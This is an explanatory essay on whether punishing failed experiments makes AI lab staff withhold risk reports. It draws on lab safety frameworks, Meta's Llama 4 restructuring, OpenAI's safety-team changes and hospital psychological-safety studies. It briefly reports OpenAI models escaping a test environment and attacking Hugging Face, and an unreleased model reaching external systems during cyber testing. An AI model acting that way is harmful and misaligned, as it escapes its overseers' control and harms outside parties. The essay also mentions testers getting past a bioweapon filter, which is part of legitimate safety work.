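# How punishing failed experiments shapes risk reporting inside AI labs

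## Failed experiments, punishment and risk reports: the terms and the argument

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. These labs' own employees run most of the tests of how dangerous a new model is. Boards, governments and customers mostly learn of a danger only after an employee reports it in writing to someone more senior. How leaders treat people who bring disappointing results may therefore affect how much anyone knows about the risks of AI. The worry is that when leaders respond to a visible failure by demoting people, cutting a team or reorganising it, other staff learn to withhold bad results or understate them.

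Researchers have studied for decades whether punishing failure discourages people in other industries from reporting risks. No published study seems to have measured this inside a frontier AI lab. The public evidence about the labs consists of policy documents, press reports and accounts from former staff.

### How results move through a lab

Work on a model begins with small experiments. Researchers try a new method and drop it if it does not help. Many of these experiments fail, which is normal in research. The methods that help go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers. The model is trained first to predict text and then, in a phase called reinforcement learning, to earn rewards for completing tasks. A large run is so expensive, and so many people are waiting for it, that the whole company notices when the results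 are disappointing.

Evaluations are tests that staff run on the model. Some measure how useful it is, and others look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists shared features that include a timetable for testing during training and before and after deployment, and conditions under which a lab would halt development.

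OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles test results. Staff run automated tests on every covered model, with pre-set score levels that signal possible danger. They compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for a deeper study, which might involve outside experts or laboratory work. If the model is over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, which protections exist, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

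Much of what is reported through this route is judgement. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or techniques may reveal more, and the advisory group weighs the quality of the tests along with the scores. A tester could soften a report without falsifying any numbers, by dropping a caveat or playing down an odd result. The people who handle these reports also depend on the leaders who ultimately receive them. The company's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group to one-year terms and picks the chair. The board committee is further removed from the leadership but still relies on it for reports and information.

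The research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so parts of this reporting structure may change.

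Releasing a model usually involves more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with different protections at each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a bad safety result could stop a colleague's training run partway through as well as delay a launch, so more people would have a reason to dislike the result.

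Anthropic publishes its assessments as Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company posts them online with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them. Since April 2026 it has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request such a review and approve the reviewers. The company must brief the trust regularly. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since July, as the current scaling policy, along with a separate policy on reporting breaches and on retaliation.

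It is less clear how well such rules protect people who report bad news. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power and recommends a named owner for each risk, board oversight, and an audit function protected from peer pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against criteria that build on that work. The companies did comparatively well on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, with ten scoring 50% or more. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored 10% or less on risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up. The scores cover only what companies wrote in these frameworks. A company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests, and some keep the relevant rules elsewhere,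 as OpenAI does with its Raising Concerns Policy.

### The terms

A *failed experiment* is a training run, method or model that did not achieve its purpose. A *finding of danger* is a result from a test that worked, showing that a model or a safeguard is less safe than people had hoped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company had concluded its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That ability is also a technical achievement, so a finding of danger can please one part of a company while it delays another. A *negative result* is any result that disappoints the people waiting for it, including both failed experiments and findings of danger.

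*Punishment* is a disadvantage that leaders impose on people because of their link to a failure, whatever the leaders call it. Dismissal, demotion, taking away someone's team or computing budget, and quietly leaving them out of the next important project all count if the failure is the reason. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in establishing the reason, since outsiders can often see what happened to someone but have to guess why.

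Stopping a project is different from penalising the people who worked on it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, eWeek reported. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause of this kind penalises nobody unless leaders add a penalty, though it can still hurt people who spent a year on the project. A lab that gives its best new projects only to people whose last one succeeded is punishing failure, even if it never says so.

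It is harder to tell whether a reorganisation is a punishment. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, and The Next Web noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Moving people around is punishment only if leaders did it because of a failure they linked to the team, and the reported order of events does not establish that. Employees who watched may still have seen it as punishment, and people decide what to report based on what they expect to happen, even if they are wrong.

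A *risk report* is any communication about possible harm, whether a chat message to a manager or a long published document. Most are internal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ways a safety incident may come to light, which are automated monitoring, escalation by an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Response teams investigate, and the company determines whether the law requires it to tell the authorities. Public reports include the system cards that OpenAI issues when it launches a model, and documents such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the scope of its redactions.

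A public report may be thin because the company cut a complete internal version before publication, not because anyone was afraid. In that case, the leaders knew what the public did not. Fear of punishment would create an earlier gap, between what employees know and what their superiors hear. This gap would come from *selective reporting*, in which employees pass on favourable results and leave out, delay or soften the others. Whoever drafts the public report cannot fix it, because the missing material never reached them.

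Outside assessors might improve risk reporting. In November 2026, OpenAI began hosting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees and for publication. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, none had committed in its framework not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

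### Four invented cases

Suppose a training run at an imaginary lab takes four months and produces a model barely better than the last one. This is only a failed experiment, since no test has shown a danger. Cancelling the planned successor would be a decision about a project, but demoting the researcher who recommended the design would be punishment, even if the lab's leaders announced it as a change of direction.

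At the same lab, a team builds a filter to stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and testers get past it in an afternoon. The result is a failed experiment for the builders, but the testers have succeeded in finding a danger. If the builders and testers are the same people, whoever writes up the danger is also writing up their own failure. A manager responsible for both groups has a similar problem. Safeguard failures do sometimes become public. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report, where it also downgraded its verdict from February.

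An evaluator then finds that a new model can break into a well-defended network with no human help. The model and the test both work, but the finding delays the launch by two months and infuriates the sales team. Suppose the evaluator loses their place on the next release as a result. This is retaliation for the report, and the definition of punishment does not cover it because the evaluator has not failed at anything. Anyone who argues from punished failures has to explain why staff would also come to expect retaliation for reports.

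Finally, suppose an engineer skips a required check before a software change that takes down the lab's monitoring system for two hours. The engineer's account of the outage is a risk report, because nobody was watching the models during that time and perhaps only the engineer knows about the skipped check. The outage itself is not a negative result, since it is neither an experiment nor a test result. Most people would allow the leaders to impose some penalty for skipping the check, but it is hard to do so without teaching the next engineer to keep quiet. Some industries use a *just culture* for this, a rule that protects honest mistakes and the reporting of them, but not recklessness or concealment.

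### The argument

The claim that punishing failure hides risk has four premises.

1. Leaders impose costs on people linked to visible failures.
2. Staff expect the same cost for reporting bad results.
3. That expectation suppresses or distorts reports.
4. Results about danger pass through the same people and channels as other bad results, so they suffer too.

Therefore leaders see less risk than exists.

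Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. A lab might demote the heads of failed training runs while its evaluators felt safe, since everyone could see that a research lead had made a bad bet and an evaluator had only taken a measurement. Staff might expect to be punished and report anyway, out of duty or because concealment looked riskier. Fear might also distort reports about disappointing products but not reports about danger, if safety testers had their own managers and could report directly to the lab's leadership. The argument is strongest in the case of the broken filter, because there the failure and the danger are the same event.

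Fear can also arise without any failed experiment. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, says that communications about the firing made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that nobody knows where the line is if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal. OpenAI's stated reason was a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). By the three researchers' account, the dispute involved contacts with outside organisations and access to an executive's email, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI punishes failure. It is relevant to whether a visible penalty makes bystanders afraid to raise problems and so damages what researchers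 call *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise problems without being punished. On that question, though, the letter is testimony from one side of a dispute about what other people feel.

The conclusion also rests on an assumption missing from the four premises, that no other source supplies the information frightened staff withhold. A log can record that a model reached the open internet even if staff are afraid to report it. Logs help much less when a finding depends on someone choosing to look, or admitting that the test a model passed was weak. The argument can hold even if nearly everyone in a lab is candid, because the lab could still miss a danger known only to two people who are afraid to report it.

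Defenders of tougher management would argue for accountability because training runs are expensive, some mistakes are careless, and leaders who never act on poor work will get more of it. They would add that safety staff have every reason to report risks, because finding danger is their job and a striking discovery can make a career. OpenAI's announcement about Astra and Anthropic's disclosure about its filters are what we would expect if they are right. But we can't tell from these two public reports how many others were held back.

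## Do AI labs punish failure? What public accounts of restructurings show

The first premise of the argument is that leaders penalise people linked to visible failures. The best public evidence for this comes from Meta, whose Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. Within five months, the head of the organisation that built them no longer led a team of comparable size. A newspaper reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team, and one of Meta's best-known scientists later said something similar on the record. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because, although it has dissolved or merged several safety teams since 2024, little connects those changes to a failed experiment. xAI has publicly blamed embarrassing behaviour by its chatbot, Grok, on employees who changed its instructions without permission, which is closer to misconduct than to a failed experiment.

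### Telling punishment from a change of strategy

A company that abandons a project has to move the people who worked on it, and from outside this can look just like a penalty. Timing is the easiest thing to check, but it isn't very informative, because punishment and sensible replanning both come after a failure. If the company was already reorganising every few months, or had planned the change before the bad result came in, the failure explains less of the change.

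A company's stated reason for a reorganisation is weak evidence of whether it punishes failure, since companies almost never announce that they are punishing anyone and can present nearly any reorganisation as a way to move faster. Private remarks by executives are stronger evidence, particularly if a journalist reports them before the reorganisation happens, because people tend to find causes for an outcome once they know it.

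Looking at who lost position is more useful. If leaders have only changed strategy, everyone on the abandoned project should move, including those who did their part well, and its heads should get jobs of similar rank elsewhere. If leaders are punishing failure, the people blamed for it should lose position, and the work may even continue under someone else while its former heads drop in rank.

What colleagues learn also depends on what the people who lost out had done. If those people caused the failure, their colleagues learn that they could lose out for failing, but have to guess whether the same is true of reporting a failure. They learn that it is when the people who lost out had reported the failure. Leaders may also penalise people for presenting a failure as a success, which could make honest reporting more attractive.

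Press coverage of AI labs is biased toward shake-ups. A failed training run rarely makes the news when the leaders simply pay for another. Press reports can therefore show that a lab has punished failure, but not how often labs do so.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's staff had reason to fear poor results well before Llama 4. In February 2025 the company laid off 3,600 people in cuts aimed at its lowest performers. In *Mark Zuckerberg warned employees to prepare for an 'intense year'*, Lake (2025) reports that some of them said their reviews had been positive. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta from 2022 until early 2026, recalls that the company measured everybody's work and pushed out roughly a fifth of its staff in a year. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, Saxe (2026) writes that people constantly gamed their metrics before performance reviews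 and that colleagues began to shun anyone who seemed to be failing. Saxe also recalls that any engineer could give blunt feedback to anyone, although how far it spread depended on prestige, connections and rank. This is one person's memory, but Saxe had top ratings, left voluntarily and misses Meta, so the account is hard to dismiss as a grudge.

That April, Meta released the first Llama 4 models, part of a family of language models that anyone could download. The company's generative AI organisation, GenAI, developed them. One of the new models, Maverick, had an impressive score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. But the model that earned the score was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a version customised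 to suit human preferences. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the customised model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced. In it, Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, credited the score to an "experimental chat version".

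A worse accusation was that Meta had trained its models on the test questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces the rumour to an anonymous post, whose writer claimed to have resigned in protest and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. Al-Dahle said the claim was "simply not true" and attributed the models' uneven quality to problems with early installations, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. Nobody has publicly verified the post, but if it is accurate, an insider objected to misleading results and felt unable to stay.

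Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, then ran late. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, noted that the launch had slipped to June and then to "fall or later", though Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Nusca's source was a Wall Street Journal article from that May, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*. Citing people familiar with the executives' views, the Journal reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress and that Meta was considering significant management changes "as a result". Meta declined to comment. The same people said Meta's engineers and researchers doubted whether Behemoth would live up to the company's public claims. Since Meta held the model back, at least some of the bad news seems to have reached whoever set the launch date.

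The first reorganisation came less than two weeks later and was mild. On 27 May Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, divided the AI staff into a products team under Connor Hayes and AGI Foundations, which took over Llama. Al-Dahle became co-leader of AGI Foundations with Amir Frenkel. No executive left and nobody lost a job, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Cox said each group would have more ownership of its work and depend less on the others. Meta had reshuffled its AI teams in 2023 for much the same purpose. Al-Dahle now shared a job and ran only part of the old organisation, but this evidence alone doesn't justify calling that punishment.

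A month later, Meta made a much bigger change. In a memo of 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg put all of the company's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion, headed the division. Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) includes the memo's full text. Zuckerberg blamed nobody and said he was excited about plans for Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but he gave the next generation of models to a new group he had spent several months recruiting. He introduced eleven recruits, described their achievements at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere, and did not mention Al-Dahle. He said several existing staff would be invited to join. According to *Life After Llama*, the first new model Meta released after the reorganisation was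 Muse Spark, not another Llama.

In July, Tijmen Blankevoort, a research scientist on Llama who had already resigned, posted a 2,000-word essay on Meta's internal message board. NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025) quotes Blankevoort as writing, "We are in a culture of fear." *Meta researcher criticizes company's AI culture in scathing essay* (2025) adds that Blankevoort had yet to meet anyone who truly enjoyed working in GenAI, and that other members of the division had complained of infighting and burnout. Both articles summarise a report by The Information. The essay appeared just after Zuckerberg's memo, but Blankevoort blamed constant performance reviews and repeated layoffs, which Meta had before Llama 4, so the essay does not prove that the reaction to Llama 4 frightened people. It supports the view that people in GenAI were afraid of losing their jobs, but it is not evidence that they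 kept bad results to themselves.

In August, Wang split the division into four teams and reassigned many of its employees, saying this would "accelerate" the work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025). The restructuring eliminated AGI Foundations. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* reported that Al-Dahle and Frenkel would both work on strategic initiatives under Wang, but Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* listed Frenkel as a co-leader of the new infrastructure team. Al-Dahle, who had run all of GenAI in April, led none of the four teams. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the changes "mundane" in a post that Techyes quoted, and said the company needed a structure for its superintelligence work after hiring new people. The Information counted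 this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months.

In October, Meta laid off about 600 people from FAIR, its long-standing research lab, and its AI product and infrastructure teams. A spokesperson said Meta wanted fewer layers and more nimbleness, according to Capoot's *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit, tells staff not to work*, which also mentions Zuckerberg's frustration after the lukewarm response to Llama 4. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and people inside Meta considered the unit "bloated", with teams competing for computing power, as R&D World reported. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) notes that the cuts spared TBD Lab, Wang's own group for building the largest models.

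These cuts are poor evidence that Meta punished staff for Llama 4, although people often cite them that way. GenAI developed Llama 4, but the cuts fell partly on FAIR. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reports that former employees had told Fortune earlier in the year that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta moved towards commercial work. When a commentator wrote that the dismissed staff were being punished for Meta's weak models, Yuandong Tian, whose team was among those cut, replied with four question marks. Wallstreetcn's *Meta layoffs follow-up* (2025), a weak source, reports that Tian complained of being thrown away after doing the dirty work. Another researcher, Jiaxun Cui, was laid off only months after joining Meta and can hardly have been responsible for Llama 4. Some of the model's builders may still have been among the 600 people cut, because Meta had moved the AGI Foundations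 staff into other teams in August.

The strongest statement about motive comes from Heikkilä's interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, which the Financial Times published in January 2026 as *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. LeCun said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole of GenAI. He added that many people had left and more would follow. His admission is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since picking the best model for each test is different from training on the answers.

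LeCun is an imperfect witness. He did not lead the Llama 4 team, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes. He was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, after Meta had made the 28-year-old Wang his manager. He called Wang inexperienced and said language models were a dead end for superintelligence. Heikkilä's article does not explain how LeCun knew what Zuckerberg thought. But LeCun worked at Meta for more than a decade and knew Zuckerberg personally.

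LeCun's account is more credible because eight months earlier, before any of the reorganisations, the Journal's sources had described executives blaming the same team. They also said that Meta was considering significant management changes, which followed. LeCun may have known some of those sources, so the two accounts might not be fully independent, but the Journal's report came too early to have been made up to explain the restructuring.

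Meta's own explanation also fits much of the record. Its models were behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it had released no reasoning model by the end of June, and Zuckerberg was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. A chief executive in that position might bring in new leaders without wanting to penalise the old ones. Hayes moved from AI products to running Threads, Meta's social network, which does not look like a penalty. Meta's explanation fits Al-Dahle's case less well, since he went from head of GenAI to co-leader of a smaller unit and then to a job outside the main teams. Zuckerberg could have both changed his strategy and penalised the people he blamed, and that is the most likely reading of the available sources. A named insider and a newspaper report from before the event are fairly good evidence for a dispute about one company's motives, though neither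 quotes Zuckerberg.

The reason for the penalty is less clear. In the Journal's account, executives blamed the team for failing to make progress on Behemoth. In LeCun's, the loss of confidence comes directly after the fudged scores, so Zuckerberg may have been angry about the misleading benchmarks as well as the weak models. The difference matters because punishing people for a weak model encourages them to hide its shortfalls, whereas punishing them for hiding shortfalls encourages them to own up. GenAI had nearly 2,000 people, most of whom presumably did not choose which version went to LMArena. If Zuckerberg did sideline all of them, honest staff suffered with the rest, and the penalty did little to reward candour.

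Meta published the misleading Maverick score in April, before Zuckerberg sidelined anyone over Llama 4, so the sidelining cannot have caused it, contrary to one popular account. Earlier pressure might have. LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg had pushed GenAI to work faster, that communication broke down, and that the unit stuck to ideas that were "safe and proved". Together with the February layoffs and the gaming of metrics that Saxe describes, this makes it plausible that the team feared a disappointing launch. But no public account shows that fear led anyone to submit the customised model, and ordinary competition for a good headline would also explain it.

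### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than they are. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Sutskever had been on the board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Leike complained as he left that safety had lost out to products. None of these events involved a failed experiment, so if Altman did make life harder for the team, the likelier causes were the board fight and disagreement about priorities.

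Altman later also pointed to a difference of outlook. When the New Yorker asked why so many safety researchers had left, he said that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A researcher at OpenAI might reasonably conclude that safety work was not the way to get ahead, which could discourage people from raising dangers even if the company never penalised a failure. The basic facts about Superalignment are well established, but any claim about why the company disbanded the team is guesswork.

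The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team looks even less like a punishment. The team of about half a dozen people explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation and gave the members other work. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. No public account links the change to a failure or a warning. Achiam had left OpenAI by August, according to The Next Web, but an unexplained departure months later is weak evidence about the earlier decision.

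In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. That same month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders held Heidecke responsible for the breach or wanted him to go, though the timing is suggestive. The merger and his departure could have had the same cause, and losing an independent department would also have given him an obvious reason to leave.

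The Financial Times reported that the Preparedness team was broken up at the end of the same month, which OpenAI disputes. Both agree that senior people in different groups now handle biological risk and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The Next Web called this a narrower job and, on most accounts, a harder one. Because the new job is demanding and covers a subject OpenAI considers important, it seems unlikely that the company meant to make an example of him.

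The case is still worth taking seriously because Preparedness assessed catastrophic risks, so its members were more likely to report a danger than to have built the model that caused it. If OpenAI had broken up the team because its findings were inconvenient, that would be much more damaging than demoting the builders of a bad model. But in early August, just after the reported break-up, the company slowed its next model because of that model's cyber abilities, which is some evidence against this motive. Leaders who wanted to silence such warnings would presumably not have acted on the next one. However, the people who made the August decision may not have been the people who had lost influence in July.

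OpenAI called the change streamlining. Altman had been telling staff to give up what he called side quests before the company sold shares to the public, and OpenAI had also shut down its video app, Sora, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The Next Web gives another argument for the new arrangement, that a central risk team can file warnings and forget them, while specialists inside the engineering groups are closer to the models. It also admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Because the main fact is in dispute and nobody is on record about the motive, the Preparedness case should count as very weak evidence that labs punish failure.

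The clearest penalty at OpenAI is still the dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which they say was not over a failed experiment. OpenAI's critics may be right that its safety staff have lost power, but that would not show that leaders penalized anyone because of a failure, as the first premise requires.

### xAI and the changes to Grok

xAI's best-known incidents involve Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before it answers anyone. In February 2025 users discovered that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin did not give a name, but colleagues could probably work out whom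 he meant.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nusca reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal policies. This time the company gave no details about the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to add checks so that nobody could change them without review.

Criticism from a boss in front of millions of people can punish an employee even if they keep their job, and xAI has not said what happened to either person. But both incidents are closer to the invented case of the engineer who skipped a required check, and neither was a failed experiment. As far as anyone outside xAI knows, neither person got into trouble for reporting a problem.

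The sources here are unusually direct, since the company and one of its founders made the accusations themselves. They are also self-serving, because calling a change unauthorised moves responsibility from the leadership to an individual, and nobody outside xAI can check whether the employee really acted alone. Babuschkin's remark about culture would worry a cautious colleague more than the statement in May, because he made the mistake sound like a matter of who belonged at the company. In May xAI at least tried to fix the process that had let one person rewrite the instructions, which suggests it wanted more than a culprit.

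Musk has been more open than most chief executives about his reasons for reorganising. In February 2026, as several co-founders were leaving, he wrote on X that xAI had restructured to work faster and had parted ways with some people as a result. The following month he wrote that the company had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He thus publicly linked a restructuring to an earlier failure, which Zuckerberg did not do in his memo. But Musk did not say which failures he meant, or whether the people who left had caused them, reported them or just wanted to leave.

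## Does fear of punishment stop people reporting? The research on psychological safety

Meta's treatment of the Llama 4 team can hide risk only if other employees conclude from it that delivering bad news would hurt them, and then withhold some of it. These are the second and third premises of the argument, and the best evidence on them comes from other workplaces, including hospitals, a furniture maker, building sites and a phone company. That evidence makes the third premise believable, since people who expect blame seem to report less. The second is less well supported, because most studies measure how safe employees feel without identifying which events made them feel that way.

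### What researchers measure

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk ...", and most later studies use this definition. Everyday examples of such risks include admitting a mistake, asking for help or telling the boss that a plan will not work. Someone who does these things may look incompetent, and may lose a promotion, a raise or a good project if they make a bad impression on whoever hands those out.

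Edmondson measured the belief by having team members rate seven statements. One is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and agreeing with it lowers the score. This is very close to a question about whether the team punishes failure, though it doesn't specify who does the punishing or how. The others include "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and one about whether anyone on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts.

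Edmondson tested whether psychological safety is a property of teams by measuring how far teammates agreed about it. She used the intraclass correlation, which is high when people on the same team give similar answers and different teams give different ones. It was 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.03 for how motivated people felt, which varies from person to person. All the teams worked for the same company under the same senior management. Staff at a lab may therefore judge the risk of reporting bad news more by how their own manager behaves than by what the chief executive did to another department, which would weaken any argument that one famous demotion stops people reporting across the whole lab.

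Psychological safety overlaps with trust but differs from it. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, explain that trust is whether I give someone else the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety is whether I think others will give it to me. An evaluator might trust a manager's technical judgement completely and still dread showing that manager an awkward result. The two are hard to separate in practice, and *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Psych Safety's digest of the 1999 paper, lists among the study's limits that its data could not conclusively do so.

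The term also doesn't mean comfort or low standards. Edmondson excluded permissiveness and constant good cheer, and noted that a close-knit team may be worse at disagreeing because its members don't want to spoil the mood. One hospital nurse told her that the drugs on the unit were so toxic that mistakes were serious, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". High standards were the reason for speaking up on that unit. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

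### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Both nurses spoke to researchers for an earlier study, which Edmondson published in 1996. She expected hospital units with good leaders and working relationships to make fewer drug errors, but she found the opposite, as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts.

The study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched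 exactly). The results were almost identical for relationships within the unit and for how well staff thought it performed. The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson's explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors that came to light. In rough terms:

recorded errors = actual errors × share of errors that come to light

Suppose one unit makes 10 errors a month and records 80% of them, while another makes 20 and records only 20%. The first unit records 8 errors and the second records 4. Anyone who compared the records would conclude that the first unit was twice as dangerous, even though it makes half as many errors.

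Edmondson had some evidence that the units differed in how much they reported. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone had volunteered the information, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that the chart reviewers had also found. If good managers had caused more mistakes, both figures should have been high. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey answers nor the error counts, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. Edmondson's tests found no relationship between leadership and harmful drug reactions that involved no human error.

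Eight units is a very small sample, though. By a rough calculation, the plausible range for a correlation of 0.74 is about 0.1 to 0.95, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey item about mistakes being held against people, which matters most for premise 3, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the error rates and was not statistically significant. Edmondson also said that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study is best known for showing that a count of reports is hard to interpret, and the small sample hardly weakens that finding.

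Incident reports are a hard way to judge an AI lab for the same reason. If the number of reports doubles after a new head of safety arrives, the lab may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report. A lab with almost no reports may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to make them. The most informative check would be Edmondson's comparison of the incidents people report with those found by other means. Labs could do this by checking what share of the incidents in their automated logs an employee had already reported.

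Another reason to apply the hospital evidence carefully is that a nurse who reports a drug error is often reporting their own mistake or a close colleague's. This is more like the invented case of the broken filter than the case of an evaluator who measures someone else's model.

### How strong is the link?

For her larger 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The main outcome was "learning behaviour", which covers asking for feedback, sharing information, talking about errors and experimenting. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when team members rated both.

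That figure is probably inflated, since someone in a good mood may rate their team highly on everything. Edmondson therefore also asked two or three managers outside each team, who received its work, to rate the team's learning. Psychological safety still accounted for 35% of the variation in their ratings, a substantial link that is hard to attribute entirely to team members' good moods.

Her interviews show more clearly what low scores look like. On one management team, people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before giving their opinions. On a product development team, some members would not question an assignment from management for fear of "getting their hands slapped". Psych Safety's digest describes a publications team that scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two teams with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the publications team said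 its leader did not want to know when things went badly. None of these people mentioned a dismissal or a demotion. They seem to have learned their caution from managers' everyday reactions, which suggests that much of the fear in a workplace would remain even if managers promised never to fire anyone for a failed project.

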